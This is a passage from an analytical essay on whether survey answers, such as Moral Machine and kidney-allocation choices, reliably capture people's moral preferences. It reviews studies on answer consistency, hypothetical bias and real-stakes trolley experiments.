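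Defenders of the AMCE reply that it measures how much a feature changes a candidate's average share of the vote, and was never meant to count majorities. Imai concludes that the two sides agree about what the number is and disagree only about whether it is useful. The same defence partly works for cars. In the example, a car that always spared the young would do what 55% of people wanted on average, and a company worried about complaints might like to know that, but the car would still lose most of the votes.

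This matters less for the Moral Machine's larger effects. No individual's AMCE can exceed 1, so the overall AMCE of 0.49 for age means that at least 49% of respondents leaned towards sparing the young. If those respondents spared the young nine times in ten instead of always, the minimum rises to 61%. A majority for the young in forced choices is therefore very likely. But a small effect, such as the 0.06 for staying on course, could come from 6% of people who always stay on course and 94% who don't care, or from a minority with strong views outweighing a majority with weak opposing ones.

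### How kidney answers become weights

Freedman and colleagues derived their tie-breaking weights from online workers' choices between two patients at a time. The patients differed in three ways: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The researchers looked for a weight w for each type of patient such that

P(people choose type i over type j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

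came as close as possible to the workers' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. If healthy young patients had a weight of 1, for instance, and some other type had 0.25, the model would say that people choose the healthy young patient 80% of the time.

When sets of matches tie on the number of transplants, the exchange program picks the set whose patients have the highest total weight. Suppose two sets are identical except that one includes a patient with a weight of 1 where the other includes a patient with a weight of 0.25. The patient with the higher weight gets the kidney every time, even though the weights reflect only an 80% preference for that patient. The program also has no record of whether the survey respondents would have given the same answers a week later.

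### Asking the same question again

Several researchers have tested whether people give the same answers when asked again. In a 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues, with fewer than 50 participants in each part, people changed their answers to controversial cases about who should get a kidney around 10–18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger test. They invited people to five sessions over about two weeks, and in each session asked them to choose one patient from each of 60 imaginary pairs. The patients differed in eight ways, including dependent children, years of life to be gained, drinking, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

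Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. When these 404 judged the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their own more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and much less consistent when the features were evenly split.

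For comparison, someone who tossed a coin for each answer would depart from their own more common answer about 34% of the time, on average, over six presentations. Even on the hardest pairs, people did much better than guessing, but they were far less consistent than one would want a judge to be. The 404 had stuck with a tedious task for at least three sessions, and the 800 or so who passed the checks but dropped out earlier may have been less careful.

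People also answer inconsistently in surveys that aren't about kidneys. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight well-known political science studies in 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. When people saw the same choice twice, moments apart, they gave the same answer only about 75% of the time. This is in line with the kidney studies, because someone who departs from their usual answer 15% of the time would give matching answers about that often (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75).

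Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, because they were more common when the choice was hard and when a person seemed to weigh more features. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because a person with fixed weights and a little random noise would also change answers most often when the choice was close, as the Thurstone–Mosteller model predicts. The link with the number of features is open to a similar doubt, since a statistical model fitted to erratic answers will tend to spread importance over many features whether or not the person considered them all.

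Changes over time provide better evidence. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and two sessions' models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was small (−0.12), but random slips alone would not produce it. The 147 steadiest participants increasingly relied on whichever feature they already considered most important, while the 153 least steady kept weighing many features and changing how much each one counted. Models trained on the least steady participants' answers made mistakes about 16 percentage points more often than models of the steadiest, and in three of four tests their predictions became less accurate over time.

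Whether a designer should use people's earlier or later answers depends on why the answers changed. Someone who ends up looking only at years of life gained may have worked out what matters to them, or may have got tired of reading eight lines of text. The later answers are better in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone.

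### Shortcuts, second thoughts and doubt

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney and why. Ten of them used cut-offs or other rules that did not count a feature in proportion to its value. Many also simplified the choice by ignoring features they thought minor, or by giving each patient a point for every favourable attribute and comparing the totals.

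These habits are sensible, but they don't fit a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight. Someone might disregard up to two drinks a day and hold anything above that against a patient. A model with one weight for drinking will wrongly predict that this person prefers a patient who doesn't drink to one who has two drinks a day. More answers from the same person would not correct the mistake, because the model cannot represent a cut-off.

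Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their decisions, sometimes because they wanted to know more about the patients. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common this is among the public. Still, the interviews reveal uncertainty that a dataset of clicks would miss, because it records confident choices and reluctant guesses the same way.

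Experiments also suggest that survey answers do not always record settled preferences. *Moral preference reversals* (2024), a series of studies in *Cognition*, found that moral judgments can fully reverse when the task changes, and concluded that people at least sometimes construct them on the spot. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) gave 179 people a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save several people is to sacrifice one, and raised and then lowered the number who would be saved. Most participants never changed their answer, but 24.6% either switched at some threshold or gave answers that depended on what they had seen before. A person who would sacrifice one to save a hundred but not to save five still has a settled preference, so only the order-dependent answers are a problem, and at most a quarter of participants gave them.

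Some surveys let people decline to choose, usually by offering to toss a coin. Someone who picks the coin toss may be unable to decide, or may have decided that the people at risk deserve the same chance, which is close to what Bigman and Gray's respondents chose. A designer should treat these two cases differently, because only the second reflects a preference about what the car or the hospital should do.

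Language models seem to have much less of this hesitation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 14 kidney choices to models from 2024 and 2025, 60 times each, and compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority. For eight models, the figure ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The comparison is partly unequal, because the human figure reflects disagreement among different people, while each model's reflects one system answering repeatedly. But the models also rarely chose a coin toss when offered one. Training them on a small set of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though the cases they were undecided about still did not match people's.

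The models agreed with most people when the patients differed only in age or only in drinking. They often disagreed with most people about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents. A researcher who used such models in place of survey respondents would therefore misrepresent some of people's preferences and nearly all of their doubt.

### Which errors cancel

Noothigattu and colleagues expect careless answers to cancel out in a large survey, and they do if the survey only has to show which option most people prefer. Suppose that 60% of people prefer to spare the young, and that everyone gives the answer they don't mean 15% of the time. The survey will show 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57% for the young. Most answers still favor the young, and a sample of a few thousand is enough to detect this. Changes of mind also cancel out if equal numbers of people move in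 each direction. A kidney exchange that only wants to know which of two types of patient the public prefers could tolerate these errors.

The size of the preference does not recover, however. If every answer has the same probability τ of being a slip, then

measured AMCE = (1 − 2τ) × true AMCE

however many people answer. With slips in 15% of answers, the survey shows 70% of the true effect. If Moral Machine users slipped that often, the true effect of age would be 0.70 and not 0.49. This also matters for the kidney weights, since slips pull them closer together. The program would still make the right choice between two individual patients, but it could pick the wrong set of matches when it adds up several patients' weights.

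Slips are also more common on some questions than on others. Keswani and colleagues found a rate of 6% for their easiest pairs and 20% for their hardest. A true effect of 0.50 would appear as 0.44 at the lower rate and 0.30 at the higher one. A survey could therefore rank one feature above another partly because people found the questions about the first feature easier.

It gets worse if people on one side of an issue are less steady than people on the other. Let 55% prefer to spare the old, but with many reservations, so that they answer against their own view 30% of the time. The remaining 45% have a simple rule in favour of the young and slip only 5% of the time. The share of answers for the young is then

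0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 59%

and a survey of the whole world would report a clear majority for the side that has fewer supporters. This is a real possibility, because the kidney participants who seemed to weigh more considerations were also the less consistent ones. Clayton and colleagues have developed a correction that uses repeated questions to estimate how often people slip. They report that it usually makes a study's results stronger but sometimes weakens or reverses them. The Moral Machine's users were very unlikely to see the same dilemma twice, so its data contain little from which anyone could estimate the slips directly.

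Errors that respondents share do not cancel out in a larger sample, just as shared biases weaken the jury theorem. Another ten million Moral Machine users would still have had no option to choose equal treatment. If "treat equally" attracted people because it sounded kind, it did so across Bigman and Gray's whole sample. A larger sample would also not close the gap between an AMCE and a majority, which comes from misreading what the average means rather than from errors in the answers.

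### A study that could settle it

Age would be the best subject for a decisive study, because it is where the existing methods disagree most and where German law departs furthest from the Moral Machine's results. Researchers could recruit a representative sample of 4,000 people and randomly assign each person one of four forms. The first would force a choice between young and old. The second would add a policy of ignoring age and state plainly that some children and some old people will die under it. The third would describe the same policy in the gentler words of Bigman and Gray's main study. The fourth would offer a coin toss and "I can't decide" as separate answers. With 1,000 people per form, each percentage would be accurate to within about three points, which is precise enough to detect differences as large as those already reported.

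The questions would need to include pairs that differ only in age, so the researchers could count how many people lean each way as well as compute an average. Everyone would answer some pairs twice in a session, to show how often they make mistakes. They would return after a week and again after three months to fill in a different form. Before the last session, half of them would hear the best arguments for and against favouring the young. At the end, the researchers would show each person any of their answers that conflicted and ask which one a car should follow, and why.

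If most people chose to ignore age on both of the forms that offered it as a policy, and stood by that choice after three months and a good argument against it, the Moral Machine's figure for age would describe how people break a tie they would rather not break, and a regulator could not cite it as public support for a rule. If support for ignoring age collapsed once people saw the deaths mentioned on the form, Awad and colleagues would be largely right, and the preference for the young would deserve more weight. If people mostly agreed with whichever form they had filled in last, the form's designer would in effect be choosing the rule, because there would be no public preference about age to build into a car.

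## What people do when the harm is real

People who answer a survey question consistently may still act differently when a real person or animal is about to be hurt. Economists call this gap between hypothetical answers and real behaviour *hypothetical bias*. Researchers can't test for it by making a car's brakes fail, so they have staged smaller dilemmas involving electric shocks, meals and money.

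Their experiments address two questions: whether a group makes the same choices in both settings, and whether one person's answer predicts what that person does. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say they would divert a harm from several victims to one, and 70 later do so. The totals match. But if 49 of the 70 who said yes diverted the harm, and so did 21 of the 30 who said no, then both groups diverted it at the same 70% rate, and knowing a person's answer would not help predict what that person did. Matching totals are enough for a regulator who only wants to know what most people would do, but anyone modelling each voter's behaviour also needs individual answers to be predictive.

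### A shock for one mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students into a laboratory one at a time. Each student saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students from the same pool read a description of the experiment and said whether they would press the button.

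Of the students facing real cages, 16% held back and left the five mice to be shocked, while 34% of those who imagined the scene said they would hold back. If the setting made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017). But most students in both groups chose to press, so a majority vote would have produced the same rule in either group.

Bostyn and colleagues had also given the students ten trolley-style dilemmas, asking how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save more, to see whether their answers predicted their actions. Among students who imagined the mice, those who approved more were more willing to press. A given rise in approval multiplied the odds of pressing (the chance of pressing divided by the chance of not pressing) by 2.14. Among students facing real mice, the same rise multiplied the odds by 1.35, an increase that could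 easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

The dilemma answers did predict how students experienced the real choice. Those who approved of sacrifice on paper pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable. Students with higher scores for psychopathic traits also approved more of sacrificing people in the written dilemmas, which has led some psychologists to suspect that such answers reflect coldness rather than concern for the greater number. But those scores had no detectable connection with whether students pressed the real button.

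Timing may explain part of the difference in how well the written dilemmas predicted the two groups' choices. The students who faced real mice had answered the dilemmas one to two weeks earlier, while the others answered them just before imagining the mice. People probably answer more consistently within a single sitting, which would make the imagined choices easier to predict.

It is also unclear how real the threat seemed to the students. They said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results. Hindsight may have inflated these doubts, because the students reported them in a debriefing where an experimenter reassured them that the mice were unharmed. Most had also felt very uncomfortable, which is hard to explain if they thought it was all staged.

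### The dispute over prediction

*Psychological Science*, which published the experiment, later printed four commentaries on it. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that Bostyn and colleagues had found a significant link in one sample but not in the other, and had not tested whether the two links differed from each other. Evans and Brandt ran that test and found no significant difference (p = 0.32). They still found the difference in how often students held back.

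The test came out this way because the original real-life figure, 1.35, is imprecise. With the usual 95% margin of error, it could be anything from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean the answers predicted nothing, and 2.14, which would mean they predicted real choices just as well as they predicted imaginary ones.

In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the experiment cannot settle whether the links differ, because it had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They still think answers to trolley dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Evans and Brandt are more optimistic, partly because of research on other kinds of choice. An analysis of 82 studies found that a measure of people's generosity based on hypothetical choices reliably predicted how they behaved when their own interests conflicted with the group's.

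Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the original analysis used the dilemma answers. The students had rated both options in each dilemma, harming the one and letting the others come to harm. Since the real choice was between those two options, Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The difference was a borderline predictor of what students did with the real mice (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction discards information, because a student who strongly approves of both options gets the same score as one who rejects both. That is true, but both students are torn, so a score near zero rightly doesn't predict which option they would choose.

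Plunkett and Greene also think it is a mistake to use trolley dilemmas mainly to test individuals. The dilemmas are most useful for revealing conflicts in how nearly everybody thinks, such as the one behind people's willingness to divert a trolley but not to push a man in front of it. Similarly, researchers can use a visual illusion to learn how sight works without measuring anyone's eyesight.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) criticised the deception because most students have heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the electric shocks were fake, and may have guessed that the shocks in the mouse experiment were fake too. They also noted that Bostyn and colleagues never asked the students which choice was morally right in the mouse dilemma. The experiment therefore compared what students did with what others said they would do, but did not test whether facing the real case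 changes a person's moral judgment.

That omission matters for public rankings because Moral Machine users judged what a car should do, not what they would do at the wheel. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that hypothetical dilemmas can reveal what people think the rules should be, even if they predict behaviour badly. Few of us will ever face such a decision, but we constantly judge those who do. Someone who would freeze in front of the cages can sincerely want a machine to spare the five. Poor prediction would therefore weaken claims about how people behave in emergencies more than claims about which rules they support.

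### Shocks to human volunteers

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues replaced the mice with people and made the shocks real. Across two experiments, 794 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful but safe shock and giving it to a third person instead. All three were working with the researchers. In an essay, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn writes that participants who chose to shock the third person had to walk up, look that person in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder.

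The participants had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers did predict their behaviour. The paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Either description suggests that the answers are only a weak guide to behaviour. But the study had four times as many people as the real-mouse sample, so it is stronger evidence for a connection than the mouse experiment was against one.

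After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain more equally. According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision told the researchers nothing about the second. This may seem odd when two-thirds of people made the same choice twice, but it is possible if one option was much more popular. If a share p of people choose the popular option each time, and the two choices are unrelated, then

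share who switch = 2p(1 − p)

which is one-third when p is about 0.79. A group could therefore split 79% to 21% in both rounds and look perfectly stable, although nobody's first choice was any guide to their second.

People who switched may still have had settled values. Someone who shocks the single person first and the pair next may be consistently applying the principle that nobody should suffer every time. A survey that treats each dilemma separately would record this person as inconsistent.

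Other participants gave reasons that trolley research usually leaves out. Some let the pair be hurt because they thought pain was easier to bear in company. One said fate had decided where everyone sat and did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Researchers commonly label inaction "deontological", as if it expressed a principle against causing harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of this research, objects to sorting responses so automatically, and the participants' explanations support the objection. People who did nothing had different reasons for it, and they might want different rules for a car.

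The researchers also varied how close participants stood to the potential victims and whether those victims were men or women. Neither had a significant effect on what people did. The result for sex gives no sign that people act on Moral Machine users' preference for sparing women when the harm is real and mild. It doesn't necessarily conflict with that preference, since a small effect could go undetected and people may treat a painful shock differently from a death.

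### Money on the tracks

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether people's answers predict their behaviour over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered six life-and-death trolley questions online four to five years earlier. In the new experiment, a trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses instead of lives. Participants could leave it on the main track or divert it to a side track, in 15 scenarios with zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track. The person deciding always kept their own dollar.

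People who had consistently minimised deaths in the old questions were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses every time. Those who had at least once failed to divert the trolley when this would have saved more lives were 18 points more likely to make the same kind of choice with money. These effects are respectable, given that people had answered the old questions years before and about a different kind of harm.

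These results are less impressive as evidence about real dilemmas. The 13-point figure includes scenarios with one empty track, where a participant could save every bonus without hurting anybody. Failing to do so suggests carelessness or spite more than a moral principle. In the scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, which resemble the trolley problem, the effect fell to seven points and could be chance (p = 0.058, even on a test for an effect only in the predicted direction). The 18-point figure depends on very few people, because Dickinson's percentages imply that only about 14 of the 301 ever made that choice with money.

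About 87% of participants minimised the losses in every scenario where both tracks had at least one bonus and one track had more than the other. Because most participants behaved alike, their earlier answers had little variation to predict. The mouse experiment had the same problem, since 84% of the students facing real cages pressed the button.

Dickinson also found that people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong, were less likely than others to minimise deaths consistently in their written answers, but more likely to minimise losses when the money was real. This reversal is a reason for caution about using written answers to predict behaviour.

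The experiment cannot show whether the group chose differently when the stakes became real, because the earlier questions were about deaths and the later ones were about money. The stakes were also tiny. A random draw determined which scenario counted and whose decision applied, so any one choice was unlikely to cost anyone money. Dickinson acknowledges that the experiment needs repeating with larger sums.

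Together, the mouse, volunteer and money experiments support a modest link between what people say and what they do. The volunteer study is the strongest evidence because it combined a large sample with real pain. Dickinson describes the results from mice as mixed, citing Plunkett and Greene's commentary and a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group.

### Why groups shift in different directions

The evidence about groups is less clear. In a 2012 experiment that Bostyn and colleagues discuss, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people a chance to profit from harming someone else. Participants said they would give up more money to spare another person mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. As with the mice, people did more harm in reality than the hypothetical case suggested, but here they did it for their own gain rather than to protect a larger number.

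Virtual reality lets researchers make a dilemma vivid without hurting anyone. Patil and colleagues (2014) and Francis and colleagues (2016) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in a simulated scene than in a written one. The mouse result was in the same direction. Both findings fit poorly with a leading theory of moral judgment, which holds that strong emotion makes people refuse to harm one person for the sake of others. If so, a more lifelike dilemma should produce more refusals. However, participants know that nobody will be hurt, so the simulations test the effect of vividness but not of real consequences.

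An experiment with meals found the opposite of the mouse result. In 2014, Colman and colleagues told participants that five children in a Ugandan orphanage were about to lose a meal, and that clicking a switch would take a meal from one other child instead. Some participants made the choice for real, and others only imagined it.

| Harm and participants | Diverted it when real | Said they would divert it | Difference |
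|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, students | 84% | 66% | +18 points |
| Lost meals, British participants | 80% | 91% | −11 points |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 49% | 73% | −24 points |

When the choice was real, most British participants still chose to save the five meals, but the clear majority among Chinese participants became an even split. A machine programmed to do what most people said they would do would have matched most people's behaviour in the first two cases but not in the third.

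Colman and colleagues suggest that people may treat mice differently from children, and pain differently from a missed meal. For the mouse results, they also suggest that calm people cannot judge how they will feel and act when upset. Bostyn and Roets stress that the meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children gained overall whatever participants chose. The children were also on another continent and would not feel the effect for weeks, while the mice were in the room. Any of these differences might explain the opposite results, but comparing the experiments cannot show which one does, because they differ in all of these ways at once.

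This makes it hard to correct a large survey with small studies of behaviour, as Savulescu and colleagues suggest doing. Adding 18 points to the share who would divert a harm, based on the mouse experiment, would have made the forecast for the meals worse. Researchers need to know which features of a situation cause the gap before they can apply a correction to deaths on the road.

Moral judgments and actions can also respond to different things. In 2015 Colman and colleagues repeated the meals experiment and added a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which participants had to drag a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. Significantly fewer people judged this permissible than judged the ordinary switch permissible, but there was no significant difference in how many people did it. Participants' judgments were still related to what they did, but judgments alone would have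 suggested a difference in behaviour that the researchers did not find.

### From shocks and dollars to deaths

These experiments can stand in for fatal accidents to the extent that people respond to the structure of a choice, such as one victim against several, rather than to how bad the harm is. Colman and colleagues cite some support for this from their earlier work, which found that judgments about imaginary economic losses follow the same patterns as judgments about imaginary deaths. But that finding only compares hypothetical answers, so it doesn't show that someone who diverts a real shock would also divert a real car. Colman and colleagues also cite evidence that preferences about redistributing pain differ from preferences about redistributing money.

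Consent is another difference. Bostyn and colleagues decided against human victims for the mouse experiment because they would need the victims' informed consent, and "voluntary victims" would distort a basic premise of the trolley problem. The later experiment used people who had agreed to the shocks. Participants might reasonably have felt freer to hurt a volunteer than a pedestrian, and they could assume that a university would not allow lasting damage.

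People can also take turns bearing mild harms, which is impossible with deaths. In the second round, many participants gave the pain to whoever had escaped it before. We can't tell from how they allocated the shocks whether the concern for fairness behind these switches would lead people to favour a lottery in a fatal dilemma or to favour saving the greater number.

The experiments mostly tested whether people would harm one to spare several, and majorities usually chose to spare the larger group, both in what they said and in what they did. The largest gap is that no experiment set a child against a pensioner, an executive against a homeless person, or a lawful pedestrian against a jaywalker. Preferences of this kind make public rankings controversial, and apart from the null result for sex in the volunteer study, these experiments provide no evidence of how people act on them.

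Even if such evidence existed, it would not be obvious that a person's action should count for more than their answer. A student who said he would leave the mice alone and then pressed the button may have discovered what he cared about, or he may have panicked as the timer ran down. Engineers write a car's rules well in advance, so they are more like someone answering a careful survey than a student with 20 seconds to act. Behaviour is more directly relevant when a rule's success depends on what the public does, such as which cars people buy.

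## When stated preferences match revealed ones

Economists have compared what people say with what they pay for decades, because governments and courts use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as a coast damaged by an oil spill. Together with similar work by political scientists and sociologists, their research suggests that answers tend to agree with choices under six conditions:

- The question matches the choice the person really faces.
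- The person has the same role in both, for example as a voter or as a buyer.
- The person believes that the answer may affect what happens.
- Nobody can gain by answering dishonestly.
- The choice is familiar.
- No answer makes the person look better than another would.

The evidence for some of these is much stronger than for others, and almost none of it concerns cars.

### The size of hypothetical bias

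Most of this research measures *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay for something. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies that compared hypothetical sums with real ones. The hypothetical sums were 21% higher on average, and the gap was larger for expensive products and specialty goods.

The gap was also larger when researchers inferred what a product was worth to people from indirect questions, such as choices between products, than when they asked for a price. Marketing researchers had assumed the opposite. The Moral Machine also inferred its weights from choices. It didn't measure amounts of money, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but the result is a reason not to assume that choices between pictures reveal people's preferences more accurately than direct questions do.

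Other estimates of the bias are far higher. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) cites one in which stated values are three times the real ones. The estimates vary too much for anyone to correct a new survey by applying a standard discount.

Familiarity explains some of the variation. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) found that statistical models of the bias improved substantially when they included task familiarity and contextual cues. This fits the larger gap for specialty goods, which people buy less often.

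Many researchers try to reduce the bias by warning respondents about it before they answer, a technique called "cheap talk". Xhakollari and colleagues reviewed 172 articles that used such a warning and printed its text. Twelve of these had tested whether the warning worked, and only three found that it clearly did. At least two of those three compared warned and unwarned respondents without observing real purchases, so they showed that the warning lowered the answers but not that it made them more accurate. A survey about dilemmas could have the same problem. Telling people that respondents often exaggerate their willingness to sacrifice themselves would probably reduce the number who say they would do it, whether or not those people had been exaggerating.

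### When a survey gives people a reason to be honest

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, think that the idea of hypothetical bias is confused. They argue that the important question is whether a survey is *consequential*, meaning that respondents believe their answers may influence a decision they care about. If respondents don't believe this, any answer serves them as well as any other, so economic theory gives no basis for predicting which they will give. An experimenter who assures participants that nothing depends on their answers therefore learns nothing about surveys that might affect policy.

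People who think their answers matter may still have a reason to mislead. Someone who might want a new product has a reason to say they would buy it, because a yes makes the company more likely to sell it and doesn't commit them to buying it. With charitable appeals, people's actual donations are misleading too. Suppose a new park is worth $50 to Ana. She might say in a survey that she would give $80, to encourage the project, and then give only $10 and leave the rest to her neighbours. Her answer and her donation differ by $70, but neither shows what the park is worth to her.

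Carson and Groves point out that surveys overpredict donations and sales of new products, but polls taken shortly before a two-candidate election predict the votes very well. An explanation based on incentives fits this pattern better than the idea that people always exaggerate when a question is hypothetical.

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, set out four conditions, taken from earlier work by Carson and Groves, that together make honesty the best reply. The respondent cares about the outcome. The authority can make people pay if the project goes ahead. The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project. And an extra yes vote never makes the project less likely, and at least sometimes makes it more likely. The proof follows the same reasoning as for a majority vote between two options. Let P be the probability that the project goes ahead and U the respondent's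 utility. Then

gain from lying = [P(after a false vote) − P(after an honest vote)] × [U(project) − U(no project)]

If Ana wants the project, the second bracket is positive. Her false vote would be a no, which cannot raise the probability, so the first bracket is zero or negative. If she doesn't want it, her false vote would be a yes and both signs reverse. Either way, the gain is at most zero, however other people vote.

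A survey with many questions must also meet the condition that each answer affects only the project it is about. The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built for cars does not meet it, because an answer about a child and a pensioner changes the average weight for age, which the car uses in all other dilemmas.

### Trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory in 2009 with 220 volunteers in Quebec City, who voted on planting rows of trees on farmland. Each voted yes or no on 12 projects that differed in length, number of rows, location and price (10 to 75 Canadian dollars). Three groups knew their votes could lead to a real planting, and that they would have to pay for it out of the $100 they had just received. Three plantings went ahead. A fourth group of 55 people paid nothing, but the researchers told them policymakers would see the results.

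One typical project was three rows of trees along 600 metres of roadside. Its average value was $59.63 in the group that paid nothing, 32% higher than the $45.05 in the main paying group. The researchers had also asked everyone how far they thought public authorities would take their choices into account. In the group that paid nothing, 25 of the 55 answered "weakly" or less. When the researchers excluded these 25, they could no longer detect a difference between the rest of the group and the people who paid.

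This is encouraging, but only 30 people remained, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. People who trust the authorities to listen may also differ in other ways from those who don't, since these beliefs were not randomly assigned. Vossler and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for hotly debated subjects on which people have entrenched views, and who should die in a car crash could well be one of those subjects.

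Other surveys have produced similar results. In *Impact of consequentiality in willingness to accept*, land managers said how much they would need to be paid to join an environmental scheme. Such demands can be 35% too high, and accounting for how strongly respondents believed the survey mattered helped to reduce the excess. Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat found that among 927 French residents surveyed about tourism, those who believed more strongly that the survey would have influence engaged more with the questions and stated lower values.

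Sun argues in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* that even people who expect a survey to influence policy have good reason to understate what the policy is worth to them if they doubt that the government will deliver what it promises. Similarly, a respondent might reject a rule for cars because they doubt that manufacturers would follow it, and a researcher would wrongly record this as opposition to the rule.

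Survey texts also often fail to convince people that their answers count, as Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026) note in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*. They describe new research suggesting that people who do believe this may feel responsible for the policy, and so think about its effects on everyone else and set aside what they want for themselves. That is a problem for an economist who wants to know what a park is worth to each respondent, but a regulator who wants to know which rule people would impose on everybody might prefer such answers.

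Zawojska and Krawczyk tested choice-matching, a method that can reward honesty even when the answers won't affect any decision. In its original form, respondents give an opinion and then guess how everyone else answered. The researchers pay each respondent partly for how accurate their own guess is and partly for how accurate the guesses are among people who gave the same opinion. Respondents think their own guesses are the best, so they want to be matched with people who guess as they do. If people who share an opinion also share expectations, respondents do best by giving their opinions honestly.

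A survey about cars could use this method without harming anyone. The assumption that people with the same preference expect similar answers from others is doubtful for a worldwide survey, because someone in Japan and someone in France could both favour the young but expect very different answers. In Zawojska and Krawczyk's own test, on solar panels in Warsaw, people stated higher values with the incentive than without it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people without an incentive simply exaggerate.

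### Survey answers and real votes

The closest match between a survey and reality comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities let citizens vote by secret ballot on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared the results with the answers of 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities, who judged imaginary applicants in 2014. The main analysis included only people who said they had taken part in the real votes, so they were answering a question they had faced before, in the same role.

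Country of origin mattered most in the real votes. Citizens were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers tried several survey designs and measured how far each design's estimates of 21 such effects were from the effects in the real votes.

| Survey design | Average error | Largest error |
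|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side, accept or reject each | 2 points | 9 points |
| One applicant, described in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points |
| Two applicants side by side, choose one | 4 points | 21 points |
| Two applicants side by side, choose one; university students and staff | 7 points | 28 points |

The best design reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, although respondents might have been embarrassed to reveal it and more than ten years had passed. The single-paragraph design looked most like the real leaflet, but its results did not show the penalty. Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid less attention to it, since 72% of those who saw it accepted every applicant, compared with 56% for the best design. A survey question therefore needs to get people to think as they would about the real choice, and making it look like the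 real choice may not be enough.

The Swiss version most like the Moral Machine, a forced choice given to students and university staff, matched real behavior least well and showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. This is a serious warning about the Moral Machine, although Bigman and Gray's more representative samples gave similar answers to it.

Even the best design predicted totals poorly. It implied that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants, when they had rejected 37%. Similarly, a survey about cars might correctly show that people care more about the number of lives than about age, but still be badly wrong about how many of them would vote for a given rule.

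### German employers

A German experiment was less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to take a survey about nearly identical applicants, and 480 completed it.

When employers thought the applications were real, they invited applicants with Turkish names seven percentage points less often than applicants with German names. In the survey, the difference disappeared, perhaps because employers did not want to admit to illegal discrimination. But the survey was also wrong about something much less sensitive. Employers said they would invite university dropouts five percentage points less often than applicants who had never started a degree, though in practice they treated the two groups about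 equally.

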